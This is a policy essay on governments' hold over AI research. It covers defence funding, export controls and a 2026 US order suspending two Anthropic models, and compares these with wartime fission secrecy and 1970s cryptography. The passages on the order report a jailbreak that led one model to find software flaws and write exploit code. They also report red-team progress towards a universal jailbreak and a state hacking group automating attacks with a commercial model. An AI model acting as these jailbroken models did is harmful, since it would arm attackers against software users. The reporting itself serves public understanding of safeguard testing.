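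The same problem arises with national budgets. Under its new strategy, UKRI will spend £555 million on defence and security in partnership with the Ministry of Defence, according to techUK's *UKRI publishes its new five-year strategy*. The strategy also includes more than £1.6 billion for AI of all kinds and £1.5 billion for life sciences. If the Treasury gave UKRI more money because ministers wanted defence research, some of the £555 million is additional; otherwise, it all came out of other research.

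The autumn Budget of 2026 contained more than £415 million for AI security. This included £120 million for the AI Security Institute, which also funds outside research, and £165 million for work on AI and biological risks. techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026) describes the money for AI security and cyber as new. TechUK represents technology companies and had asked for some of this money, but it also pointed out that the Budget repackaged existing money for quantum technology, which makes its description more credible. The AI security money had not yet had time to change what researchers do.

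Even new money may not buy much new research if there are too few people to do it. Training an AI researcher takes years, so in the short run employers mostly compete for existing ones. For example, two university laboratories might each have £1 million and employ ten researchers at £100,000 each. If the defence ministry gives one laboratory another £200,000 and both compete for the same 20 people, the cost of a researcher rises to £110,000. The laboratory with defence money can then afford 10.9 researchers, while the other can afford only 9.1 instead of ten. The total is still 20, so all the extra money has gone into salaries.

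Real labour markets are less rigid than this. Higher pay can bring people back from abroad or from advertising companies, and AMIAD lists recruiting young talent among its aims. French universities lose nothing if AMIAD's new staff would otherwise have left France, but they lose teachers as well as researchers if those people would have become lecturers. AMIAD's growth from 100 to 300 people would be tiny relative to the French labour market, but it could matter a good deal in a narrow speciality such as robot navigation.

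Experience from older defence industries may not apply to AI. A company that makes missiles has few civilian customers, so a government contract can pay for research it would not otherwise do. Mistral already has commercial reasons to work on models that handle images and text, and would probably have done so without AMIAD. Defence money is also a small part of what the world spends on AI. techUK concedes that even Britain's programme to build up its own AI companies is modest by global standards. Defence funding is more likely to make a difference in subjects that companies neglect, such as robots that must work while an enemy jams their signals.

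### What researchers gain and what it costs them

Of the benefits defence agencies offer university AI researchers, computing power is the hardest to get elsewhere. The French armed forces ministry says its supercomputer near Paris is the most powerful classified one in Europe. But it was built to handle secret data, so doctoral students without a security clearance are unlikely to benefit from it. ENSTA's drone arena may help more academics, because research on robots that fly outdoors depends more on space than on secrecy.

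These cases only partly support defence money's reputation for stability. A permanent post at the Turing and a three-year agreement with Mistral are longer commitments than many research grants. However, AID began 2025 under budget constraints while it waited for France to pass a finance law, and the Turing spent the year after Kyle told it to concentrate on defence cutting projects and waiting for a new head. Funding that depends on a minister's priorities can end when the minister leaves, though at the Turing it so far hasn't.

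Secrecy is harder to measure. At the *Workshop on Defence and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), AMIAD staff presented work on robotics and on identifying the camera that took a photograph, in the same programme as university researchers. At least some of the agency's science is therefore open, but the programme can't show how much it keeps secret.

The change in what people study is the best-documented cost, but the evidence comes mainly from one institution, the Turing. In December 2024, scores of its staff signed a letter saying that they had lost confidence in the leadership, and in the summer of 2025 some made whistleblower complaints about the institute's finances and culture. That September, critics told Times Higher Education that the turn to defence would harm Britain's ambitions in AI (*UK's AI powerhouse hopes undermined by Turing pivot, say critics*, 2025). The staff complaints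 are not clear evidence that they opposed military research, because the December letter came seven months before Kyle's and many of the people who complained were also at risk of losing their jobs.

French researchers have shown more interest, at least in public. A defence research centre at Institut Polytechnique de Paris, the group of schools that includes École polytechnique and ENSTA, holds an annual workshop. Attendance rose from 230 in 2023 to 320 in 2024 and 430 in 2025 (CIEDS, 2025). Company staff and military experts also attend, so academics may account for little of the growth.

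The protests and attendance figures don't show how many AI researchers would accept military work, because they cover only people who chose to complain or attend. Researchers' willingness would probably also depend on the task. Someone who is happy to help AMIAD detect faked images may refuse to work on choosing targets, and a question about "defence" in general would hide that difference.

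## Restrictions on people, publication and access to models

Researchers can't avoid government restrictions by turning down defence money. A government that treats AI as strategic can limit who joins a laboratory, what its staff publish, where they travel and which models they use. In June 2026, for example, the US government cut foreign nationals off from two new Anthropic models, and even researchers in allied countries lost access overnight.

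### Five instruments

| Instrument | Who decides | Who it applies to | What a researcher must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vetting | A ministry, security service or employer | Applicants for sensitive posts or courses, sometimes only those of certain nationalities | Disclose their background and wait for approval |
| Export control on knowledge | A licensing authority, such as the US Commerce Department | Anyone who would share controlled technology abroad or with a foreigner | Get a licence before sharing, usually through the employer |
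| Classification | The government body responsible for the information | Everyone without a security clearance | Obtain clearance, and official permission to publish |
| Limits on travel and partnerships | A ministry, funder or employer | Staff with valuable knowledge, or anyone who works with a listed institution | Ask permission before a trip or an agreement |
| Limits on access to models | The developer, sometimes on a government's orders or at its request | Everyone outside an approved group | Apply to join the group, or use a weaker model |

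Export controls can apply to knowledge even when it doesn't leave the country. If an engineer in Boston shows a controlled design to a Brazilian colleague at the next desk, American law treats this as a "deemed export" to Brazil. Permanent residents of the United States don't normally count as foreign for this purpose. The rules generally exempt published research, so they mostly affect unpublished code, designs and private systems.

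The Commerce Department can also require a single company to get a licence for a particular product by sending it a private "is-informed" letter. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a congressional committee in July 2026 that the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications, don't have to approve these letters. S&P Global (2026) reports that the committee's senior Democrat objected to using private letters instead of open rules that apply equally to everyone.

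The rules themselves can be classified. For example, the threshold for "covered" models under the American executive order of 2 June 2026 is secret. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* contrasts this with the European Union's AI Act, which states publicly when the AI Office may demand information about a model or evaluate it.

In a company laboratory, the employer usually decides what staff may disclose. On 9 October 2026, for example, OpenAI said it had fired three researchers for breaking its policies on sensitive information. The researchers published their own account. A researcher who wants to share a finding may have to comply with state restrictions as well as company rules like these.

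### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted organisations that use it to find and fix software flaws.

Three days later, at 5.21 p.m. in Washington, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary, requiring it to get a licence before giving either model to "any destination worldwide" or to any foreign person, wherever that person was. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report published by News Times. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known use of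 American export controls against a particular frontier model on national security grounds.

The order applied to a French student in California as well as to one in Lyon. It also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. It seems to have covered an American working in Paris, because Lutnick's wording included destinations as well as people.

Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it went beyond the legal requirement and disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available, and researchers could go back to Opus 4.8 the same evening.

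Research groups would have had a harder task if Anthropic had kept the models running for Americans, because the rules can also apply to software that sends requests to a model automatically. For example, a laboratory in Ohio might have had a shared coding assistant that always used Anthropic's newest model. If one member of the laboratory were an Indian citizen on a student visa, the laboratory would have had to find every tool that called Fable 5 and then switch the model, exclude that person or make sure a licence covered the use.

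### What was wrong with Fable 5

Press reports differ on how fully Lutnick explained the restrictions. Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that he feared the models could reach intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Bloomberg reported that he gave no basis for the restrictions. Both reports could be right if he named a danger but gave no evidence for it. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) also says the letter lacked specific details.

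Anthropic later identified the trigger as a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a "jailbreak", a way to get round a model's safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tested could write the same demonstration, including Haiku 4.5, one of its weaker models. If so, the order did little to keep that ability from attackers.

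Anthropic had strong commercial reasons to play the problem down. It had filed for a stock market listing weeks earlier, and its latest valuation was above $900 billion. Its argument depends partly on how it classifies jailbreaks:

- A minor jailbreak unlocks something that the filters block only as a precaution.
- A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one dangerous behaviour.
- A universal jailbreak unlocks a wide range of them.

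Anthropic put the Amazon method in the first group and said that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5.

Xander Davies, who leads the red team at Britain's AISI, wrote on 9 June that his colleagues had got malicious answers to single questions within a few hours. After two more days of testing, they could sometimes get the model to take several malicious steps with software tools. Davies called this "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). That doesn't contradict Anthropic, since making progress towards one doesn't mean having one. But a real attack takes many steps, so AISI's result is more concerning than a single piece of code that older models could also write.

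### Whether intelligence caused the order

No intelligence assessment is known to have caused the order. Kessler told Congress that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that was the job of CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for testing models. He would neither confirm nor deny a report in The Wall Street Journal that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House, but said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call".

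Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after the company improved them, and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, CAISI's role is harder to understand, because the department's own testers thought well of safeguards that the department had considered inadequate. CAISI may have formed its view only after the order, or it may have thought that even very strong safeguards were not enough for a model this capable.

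Secret intelligence may still have played a part. Four members of Congress, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick on 18 June that they understood the order to rest on a rule about "military intelligence end use". They asked for the factual basis of that finding, the tests behind it and the names of the bodies that had prepared them (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They also asked whether other models had the same ability, and whether anyone had given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem first. They offered to discuss the answers in a classified meeting if necessary.

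The Five Eyes cyber agencies issued their warning about frontier models on 22 June, ten days after Lutnick's letter, so the warning cannot have prompted the letter. AISI's tests came before the letter, but there is no public evidence that Lutnick relied on them.

### How the controls ended

Anthropic's engineers met Commerce Department officials on 15 June and spent the next two weeks on the problem. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June and said that companies no longer needed a licence, even for deemed exports, as Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown.

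Mythos 5 remained limited to approved organisations, and Australia, a Five Eyes member, regained access to Fable 5 but not Mythos 5, according to Information Age's *Australia regains Anthropic's Fable AI but not Mythos* (2026). Anthropic said it was still working with the US government to extend access to its other partners in the US and abroad.

Anthropic also accepted conditions requiring it to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, according to Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters. The company separately promised American officials earlier access to its most capable models, staff to help test them and a large amount of computing power.

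This settlement has drawbacks for ordinary researchers. Anthropic trained a new filter that stops the Amazon method more than 99 per cent of the time but also blocks harmless coding requests more often than before. The older Opus 4.8 answers the blocked requests. A programmer in Leeds fixing bugs in hospital software may get a weaker model's help because of a deal between an American company and American officials.

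The episode also made it less voluntary for developers to give the government early access under the executive order of 2 June. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they declined. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) calls the administration's approach volatile and argues that it undermines global safety and governance.

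### How allied governments and researchers responded

Keir Starmer, then Prime Minister, had his government lobby for a British exemption over the weekend after the order. *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption* (Stan, 2026) reports that a source close to President Trump told The Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one. The claim comes from one anonymous source, but it fits the outcome, since Britain regained access to Fable 5 on the same day as everyone else.

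AISI had tested both models before release, so Britain had helped to examine models that the order then barred its citizens from using. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a House of Lords debate on 16 June in which members drew different lessons from this. One thought that the Americans had simply used the law available to them to act on a security flaw. Another wanted Britain to have its own restriction, a legal power for AISI to delay or stop dangerous models, because Anthropic had gone ahead with the release after AISI found ways around the safeguards. Lord Tarassenko, who advises the Alan Turing Institute, said that the institute could lead a team to train a British model for "millions of pounds, not billions of dollars". The minister preferred to build up British strengths that other countries need, such as specialised AI hardware.

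Other governments avoided blaming Washington outright. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said that nobody had done anything wrong but that countries would be wrong not to diversify (Bloomberg Government, *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models*, 2026). The European Commission said that such measures should not discriminate against partners (Reuters, *EU Commission looking at practical consequences of Anthropic decision, spokesperson says*). In Singapore, a member of parliament asked how far behind the frontier it would be acceptable for the country to be. The digital ministry said that access to frontier models helps with specific uses such as advanced research (MDDI, 2026).

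Researchers and security specialists were blunter. The day after the order, Australians published an *Open Letter Opposing the Suspension of Australian and US Allies Access* (2026), which called on their government to act. Within a week, more than 100 senior American and allied cyber experts had asked Washington to lift the restrictions. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* reports that leading figures said the order had backfired by weakening shared defence. But it finds that trust between European and American cyber specialists stayed strong because of years of joint operations.

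European researchers disagreed about the remedy, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*. Some wanted huge joint investment in European AI, while others thought that Europe could not compete and should secure access through contracts and trade policy. An ordinary contract would not have helped in June, because a company can't lawfully supply a customer if its government requires a licence and doesn't grant one. An agreement between governments might give more protection, if the American side could not suspend it as quickly as Lutnick acted.

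Philippe Baptiste, France's research minister, warned that such a "kill switch" threatened progress in mathematics and other advanced sciences. IO+'s *US lifts ban on Anthropic AI models in Europe* (2026) claims that the shutdown severely disrupted European laboratories that had already built the models into their work. Widespread disruption of this kind is unlikely, because Fable 5 had been public for only three days. More likely, laboratories could not start some work in June and became somewhat less confident about planning long projects around an American model.

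### Limits without an order

Later in June the White House asked OpenAI to release its GPT-5.6 model only to a small number of government-approved partners. SC Media UK's *What US AI Restrictions Mean For UK Security Leaders* attributes the request to the model's advanced capabilities. No intelligence assessment is publicly known to have prompted it. Such a request can have much the same effect as an order, but it gives a foreign researcher even less to challenge, since there may be no licence to apply for and no legal finding to dispute.

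Britain's testers lost access in a different way on 1 September, when Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without first submitting it to AISI, although it had given similar American organisations access. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* attributes this to the Financial Times. The EU's cyber agency, ENISA, had no access to Mythos 5.1 either, even though the EU had negotiated the agency's access to Mythos in early June. These reports describe a company's choice and don't establish that American officials asked for it, let alone that intelligence lay behind it.

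Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a London think tank, called the FT's report "just the start of what is to come". In The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, he argues that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, and that any British strategy that relies on AISI beyond the next two years "is unserious". Later events only partly support him. OpenAI let AISI test GPT-6.2 Astra before its November launch, so access still depended on the company.

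### Theft, espionage and misuse

Governments have reason to worry about the theft of AI trade secrets. In 2024 the FBI arrested Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen who had worked as an engineer at Google. Prosecutors alleged that over about a year he had uploaded more than 500 confidential files, including material on the data centres Google uses to train AI, while secretly working for two Chinese start-ups, one of which he had founded. ABC News' *Chinese national arrested after allegedly stealing AI trade secrets from Google* reports that he advertised his own company by citing his experience with Google's system. A rival who obtained such designs could save years of engineering, even without access to a finished model.

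On 9 October 2026 the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer, a Saudi citizen. Prosecutors accuse him of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room in San Francisco, where OpenAI found it on 30 September, plugged into the back of a television. The Straits Times' *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI engineer over covert recording device, DOJ says* reports that the company saw no sign that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. The criminal complaint doesn't explain what he might have wanted to do with any recordings, according to The Times of Israel's *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI employee accused of bugging company conference room* (2026), so the allegations don't show that he was spying for a state.

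A rule based on nationality might not have helped in the OpenAI case, because the engineer had been a permanent resident of the United States since 2020 and export controls on "foreign persons" would not normally have covered him. His employer identified him by tracing the device, and Google confronted Ding after it learned of some of his uploads. Checks on behaviour, such as alerts for unusual downloads, also work against disloyal citizens. However, Google's alert came late, and cases that ended in an arrest can't show how many thieves vetting deters or how many are never caught.

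Insider theft also does little to justify the June order, which was about what outsiders might do with a product on sale. A more relevant case is from late 2025, when, by Anthropic's account, which RUSI cites, a Chinese state-sponsored group used a commercially available model to automate most of an operation against about 30 targets. A state's hackers may well try the same with a stronger model, so a government has good reason to care about a jailbreak. But those hackers can also buy accounts in other people's names, while a foreign doctoral student will usually give her real name, so a ban by nationality may stop the student more reliably than the hackers.

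### Lost talent and collaboration

There is much less evidence on lost talent than on lost access. During the Lords debate, one member said that many leading researchers in the United States were deeply concerned about the administration's actions, and asked how Britain would attract them. The minister mentioned visas, computing power and a Global Talent Taskforce. Neither said how many researchers had moved. The June order lasted 18 days, too short to visibly affect where people take jobs or whom they write papers with.

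The damage to collaboration is easier to see, because some of the excluded people were doing security work. AISI's testers, who had broken through some of Fable 5's safeguards within hours, were foreigners, so Lutnick's order covered them. It also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom might have helped to repair the fault. RUSI's researchers have found that outside evaluators will need more access to help developers find jailbreaks as models become more sophisticated. A restriction that shuts these evaluators out may leave more flaws for attackers to discover first.

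Whether vetting is worthwhile depends on numbers that governments rarely publish. In an invented example, 10,000 people apply for research posts and five of them intend to steal. The checks catch four of the five but also wrongly refuse 2 per cent of the honest applicants, or about 200 people. If each wrong refusal costs £100,000 in lost research, the total is £20 million, and the policy pays for itself only if each thief it caught would have done at least £5 million of damage. Someone who copied the weights of a frontier model could easily do more than that. A university group that works with published models has little that a spy could not download, so the same checks there would mostly turn away honest people.

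## Earlier cases of state interest in a science

Physicists in 1939 and cryptographers in the 1970s worked in open research communities whose subjects suddenly mattered to governments. Many letters, cables and secret reports from both periods are now public, so outsiders can check what secrecy achieved in those fields, which nobody can yet do for AI.

### Szilard's campaign and Joliot's refusal

At the end of 1938, researchers in Germany found that a neutron can split a uranium nucleus, a process called fission. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* uses private papers and interviews to reconstruct what physicists did next. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian who had moved to New York to escape the coming war, had worried about such a discovery for years. If each split nucleus released more neutrons, those neutrons could split other nuclei and start a chain reaction, and perhaps an explosion.

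Whether a chain reaction would work depended on how many neutrons each fission released. At least half of the neutrons must split another nucleus to keep the reaction going if each fission releases two, but about 29 per cent is enough if it releases three and a half.

Szilard wanted physicists to keep Nazi Germany from learning whether fission releases neutrons, which a chain reaction would require. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, thought a chain reaction unlikely and replied "Nuts!" On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris about the danger of bombs, and promised to cable if the physicists in New York agreed to stop publishing. No cable arrived for weeks, and in March Joliot and his colleagues Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski reported in *Nature* that fission releases neutrons.

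Fermi and Szilard had found the same thing and asked the *Physical Review* to hold their papers. On 31 March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Halban with a plan. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, to establish who had discovered what, but the journals would not print them until the danger had passed. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange copies privately. Two prominent British physicists promised their support.

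Joliot refused because he believed in open science and doubted that everyone would keep to the agreement. His team might also lose funding for nuclear power if others published first. He thought bombs were many years away and that private copies would reach Germany anyway. An American news agency had also reported a related result in February, so the secret already seemed to be public.

Smyth gives a simpler and less reliable account in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the American government's history of the bomb project. He attributes Joliot's refusal to a single letter in the *Physical Review* and counts Fermi among the people behind the campaign for secrecy. The cables and recollections that Weart collected show that Joliot had several reasons and that Fermi went along reluctantly.

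On 22 April the French team published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but the estimate convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. Publication clearly informed rivals in this case, because it led scientists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments. Soviet physicists may have done so for the same reason.

### Voluntary censorship in 1940

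When war broke out in September 1939, physicists in France, Germany and Britain stopped publishing on fission. The physicist Lew Kowarski later described the pre-war exchange with Fermi as "a kind of collaboration by publication", in an interview quoted in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *World War II*. American physicists continued to publish. The US government had a uranium committee, but in April 1940 an admiral who attended one of its meetings told the scientists to organise any censorship themselves.

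Within weeks, Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin persuaded journal editors to send him papers they were unsure about printing. He circulated these to a small committee of physicists and told the editors whether to print them. No law required anyone to take part. Smyth calls the arrangement "very successful", though he adds that most physicists soon joined war projects and had few papers to submit.

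Two withheld results mattered most. Fermi and Herbert Anderson had found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable as a moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor. German scientists later measured carbon themselves, wrongly concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons, and turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, but never obtained enough of it. Louis Turner of Princeton had predicted that a reactor could produce a new element, now called plutonium, that would be suitable for bombs.

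Weart thinks publishing the carbon figure "might conceivably" have changed the course of the war. It would have given the Germans a reason to repeat their measurement, but nobody can know whether a reactor would then have led to a German bomb in time. The secrecy was also incomplete. On 15 June 1940 the *Physical Review* printed a paper describing the first step of the process Turner had predicted, because the Berkeley researchers who wrote it had not seen the connection with fission.

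Secrecy also slowed research in friendly countries. British scientists followed the French in preferring deuterium and thought carbon an unlikely choice. Seeing the secret American figure for carbon might have changed their view.

Individual researchers lost time and recognition. Anderson had to withhold his doctoral thesis when it was already in proof. Szilard suggested extra pay for any physicist "who has not yet made a name for himself", since such physicists gave up more by not publishing. In Britain in November 1940, Peter Blackett found four fission papers that he had set aside because of secrecy and then forgotten for months. They came to light 66 years later, according to The Register's *Royal Society unearths top secret nuclear research* (2007). The *Physical Review* published the discovery of plutonium only after an atomic bomb had destroyed much of Nagasaki, according to *When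 Scientific Publishing was Withheld*, karvind's summary of an article on the journal's wartime silence.

### How silence can inform a rival

In 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist serving as a lieutenant, looked through recent foreign journals and noticed that articles on nuclear subjects had disappeared. He concluded that Western scientists were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme, according to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, a short anniversary article.

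Flyorov could draw this conclusion because he expected to see new papers on fission, whose absence a reader without his knowledge might not have noticed. He had helped discover that uranium can also split without being hit by a neutron, so he knew that fission was an active subject and that its researchers had every reason to continue.

Silence can also have innocent causes. Smyth says American physicists were moving to other war work. The lack of an American response to a Soviet discovery reportedly helped convince the Soviets that a bomb project existed, but Ptak, a bookseller who writes about the history of science, points out that the pact between Stalin and Hitler had given Americans another reason not to respond.

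Bayes' rule shows how much alternative explanations matter. In an example with invented figures, a reader starts with a 10 per cent belief that a secret programme exists, and thinks such a programme would make the articles disappear with 90 per cent probability. If war work alone would make them disappear with 20 per cent probability, their disappearance raises the reader's belief to 0.09 ÷ (0.09 + 0.18), or 33 per cent. If papers on other branches of physics are still appearing, war work is a poor explanation. With a 2 per cent probability that war work alone would make the articles disappear, the reader's belief rises to 0.09 ÷ (0.09 + 0.018), or 83 per cent.

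Censorship is therefore easiest to notice when it removes a whole subject and leaves neighbouring subjects alone. Withholding one number, such as the figure for carbon, is much harder to notice. People also learn less from the absence of papers than from reading them. Flyorov could infer that a programme existed, but not that carbon would work in a reactor.

A Soviet diplomat could have learned much about the censorship from TIME, without studying physics. A wartime item in the magazine reported that American science bodies had announced "voluntary censorship" of publications, that atomic research at the University of California had become secret, and that the *Physical Review* now came out once a month instead of twice.

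It is also doubtful that Flyorov's letter started the Soviet bomb project. In February 1941 the physicist V.A. Maslov had already urged the defence commissar to develop military uses of atomic energy, drawing on research mostly published abroad (*Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People’s Commissar of Defence of USSR*, 1941). Högselius and Klüppelberg, in *Bomb geographies*, attribute the Kremlin's greater interest to intelligence reports on British and American work, received after the German invasion of June 1941. Even Scientific Russia says that the army recalled Flyorov from the front in 1943 because intelligence had confirmed the Western project. His case is good evidence that an expert can learn from a lack of publications, but weaker evidence that this led the Soviet government to act.

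### Public-key cryptography, discovered twice

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key, which was a serious burden for armed forces with thousands of users. James Ellis of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, recounts in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* how a wartime report gave him the idea for avoiding this. The report described a telephone on which the listener adds noise to the line and then subtracts it, so that an eavesdropper hears only noise even though the speakers share no secret beforehand. Ellis proved in January 1970 that written messages could work on the same principle, but he had no practical method.

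His colleague Clifford Cocks supplied one in November 1973. The recipient multiplies two large prime numbers and sends only the product. Anyone can use the product to encode a message, but decoding it requires the original primes, which are very hard to work out from the product.

Malcolm Williamson, also at GCHQ, found a way for two people to create a shared secret key by exchanging messages in public. Say they openly agree to use powers of 3 and to keep only the remainder after dividing by 17. One secretly chooses 6 and sends the remainder of 3⁶, which is 15. The other secretly chooses 7 and sends the remainder of 3⁷, which is 11. The first person raises 11 to the power of 6, the second raises 15 to the power of 7, and both get a remainder of 8, which is their shared key. An eavesdropper can see 3, 17, 15 and 11, but not the secret powers. With numbers hundreds of digits long, finding those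 powers is impractical for an ordinary computer.

GCHQ kept all this secret. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford published the general idea and the shared-key method in 1976. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT described essentially Cocks's method, now called RSA, in April 1977. Secrecy therefore kept Cocks's discovery from the public for less than three and a half years.

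Ellis died in November 1997, weeks before GCHQ began to release its papers and the public learned of his work. GCHQ is not a neutral source, since its claim to the earlier discovery rests on its own files, but Diffie accepted that both sides had made the invention, according to Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers*. GCHQ published Ellis's two original papers only in 2016, as The Register's *GCHQ* (2016) reports.

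The academics also developed the idea further than GCHQ did. Ellis once told Diffie that "you people made much more of it than we did", according to *So who invented public key encryption?* (2019). GCHQ's mathematicians had no companies or universities to test and extend their work, and the agency had little need for codes that strangers could use to shop or sign contracts.

### American attempts to control cryptography

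In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an employee of the US National Security Agency (NSA), warned the engineers' institute that published Hellman's papers that it might be breaking arms export law. He gave only his home address, and a Senate committee later found that he had acted on his own. Stanford Magazine's *Keeping Secrets* (2014) recounts that a university lawyer thought publication was legal but advised against letting students present their work at a conference that October. Hellman presented his two students' work while they stood beside him on stage, and nobody prosecuted them.

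The government also used patent law. In 1978 officials ordered George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, to keep an encryption device secret or face a $10,000 fine and two years in prison, according to *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982). The order gave no reasons and no end date. Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order for a cheap voice scrambler. After protests and wide press coverage, officials withdrew both orders within months.

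The NSA was divided over the scrambler. A reader's comment on Schneier's *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s* (2021) quotes an internal account in which two of the agency's directorates saw no need for secrecy because the technology was already widely known. A third disagreed, and the NSA's director, Bobby Inman, chose to "err on the side of national security".

The NSA and the academics each knew something the other did not. The NSA knew which foreign codes it could read and how long American equipment had to last. The academics saw that businesses would soon need to protect their computers. Inman learned this only when he visited the academics in California. Hellman had tried to stay out of the agency's way, but its staff would not tell him which subjects to avoid. A list would have shown him, and anyone he told, where the agency thought the weaknesses lay.

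Inman then tried to get a law restricting cryptographic research, but the bill was "dead on arrival", according to the NSA's own history. A group of academics, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel proposed a voluntary system in which authors would send papers to the NSA when they submitted them to a journal. Only one member, Davida, dissented, because he feared that voluntary review would lead to compulsory review. By 1982 the NSA had seen about 46 papers and objected to two, and it settled both cases with the authors. The system lasted about a decade and then "fell apart", in Inman's words, because uses for cryptography had multiplied.

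The NSA had more success with money and technical standards. It reviewed grant applications to the National Science Foundation, a civilian funder, and offered to fund Adleman's research. Adleman feared that his results would become secret and took the civilian grant, but its terms gave officials up to 60 days to review any findings that might need classification. The NSA could also miss important work. Rivest's earlier grant proposal was too general to reveal the threat, so the agency approved it, and the grant helped to produce RSA.

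The NSA pressed IBM to shorten the key of the Data Encryption Standard, a cipher that banks would use, from 64 bits to 48, and they settled on 56. Each bit removed halves the number of possible keys, so a 56-bit key is 256 times easier to find by exhaustive search than a 64-bit one. NSA director Bobby Inman publicly denied in 1979 that the agency had tampered with the standard to weaken it, but the agency's declassified history contradicts him.

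The dispute continued into the 1990s. In April 1993 the White House announced a voluntary plan for encryption that officials could unlock with stored keys (ACM, 1994). The National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) reports that officials had applied export rules even to scientific meetings inside the United States, because foreigners might attend.

It is hard to show that American secrecy delayed any foreign government. Inman says the researchers' ideas spread more slowly than he had expected because demand for encryption outside governments was low. The agency therefore encountered less encrypted foreign traffic than it had projected. He has also changed his mind about the balance of risks. After thieves stole designs for the F-35 fighter, he said in hindsight he would have asked how quickly researchers could make strong encryption available.

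### How AI differs

| | Fission, 1939–42 | Cryptography, 1970s and 1980s | AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who leads | Physicists at universities and institutes | Secret agencies and a few dozen open researchers | Private companies |
| What a leak gives a rival | Knowledge, but not the uranium or factories | A method that a programmer can use | Possibly a finished model |
| Groups near the frontier | Two for the main experiment of early 1939 | A small field, with fewer than 100 papers a year | Several companies, with open models months behind |
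| What outsiders can see | Papers, and some large laboratories | Papers and talks | Products, chip purchases and data centres |

Because companies lead in AI, silence about research is a less reliable sign of a secret state programme than it was in 1942. OpenAI never published the size of GPT-4, for commercial reasons. If a company stopped describing its training methods, a foreign analyst would struggle to tell whether it was responding to an intelligence agency or to competitors. A sudden government order is more revealing. When the US Commerce Department restricted two Anthropic models in June 2026, foreign intelligence services learned that American officials considered those models dangerous.

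Secrecy has to protect different things in AI than it did in nuclear physics, because a trained model can be copied. A German physicist who learned how weakly carbon absorbs neutrons would still have needed tonnes of pure graphite and uranium to build a reactor. Someone who steals a model's weights can run it on rented computers, and a developer can't recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. This strengthens the case for guarding weights but not for censoring every paper, since many papers would save a capable rival only a little time.

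Voluntary agreements are harder to reach in AI because more groups have to consent. Szilard needed the consent of very few laboratories, and his effort failed because one refused. If each group independently has a 90 per cent chance of agreeing, the chance that all agree is 81 per cent for two groups but only 35 per cent for ten. Rivals also catch up sooner in AI. Open models trail closed ones in cyber abilities by only months, whereas GCHQ had Cocks's method to itself for years. The lag might be longer if companies kept their best models entirely private, because competitors learn from products as well as papers.

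Analysts can watch computing power even when nobody publishes. American officials had a similar clue in April 1940, when they heard that a large part of a Berlin institute had been set aside for uranium research. A data centre is easier to find than a mathematician working on paper, but its size doesn't reveal whether its operator is training AI for a weapon, a chatbot or no new model at all.

### What carries over

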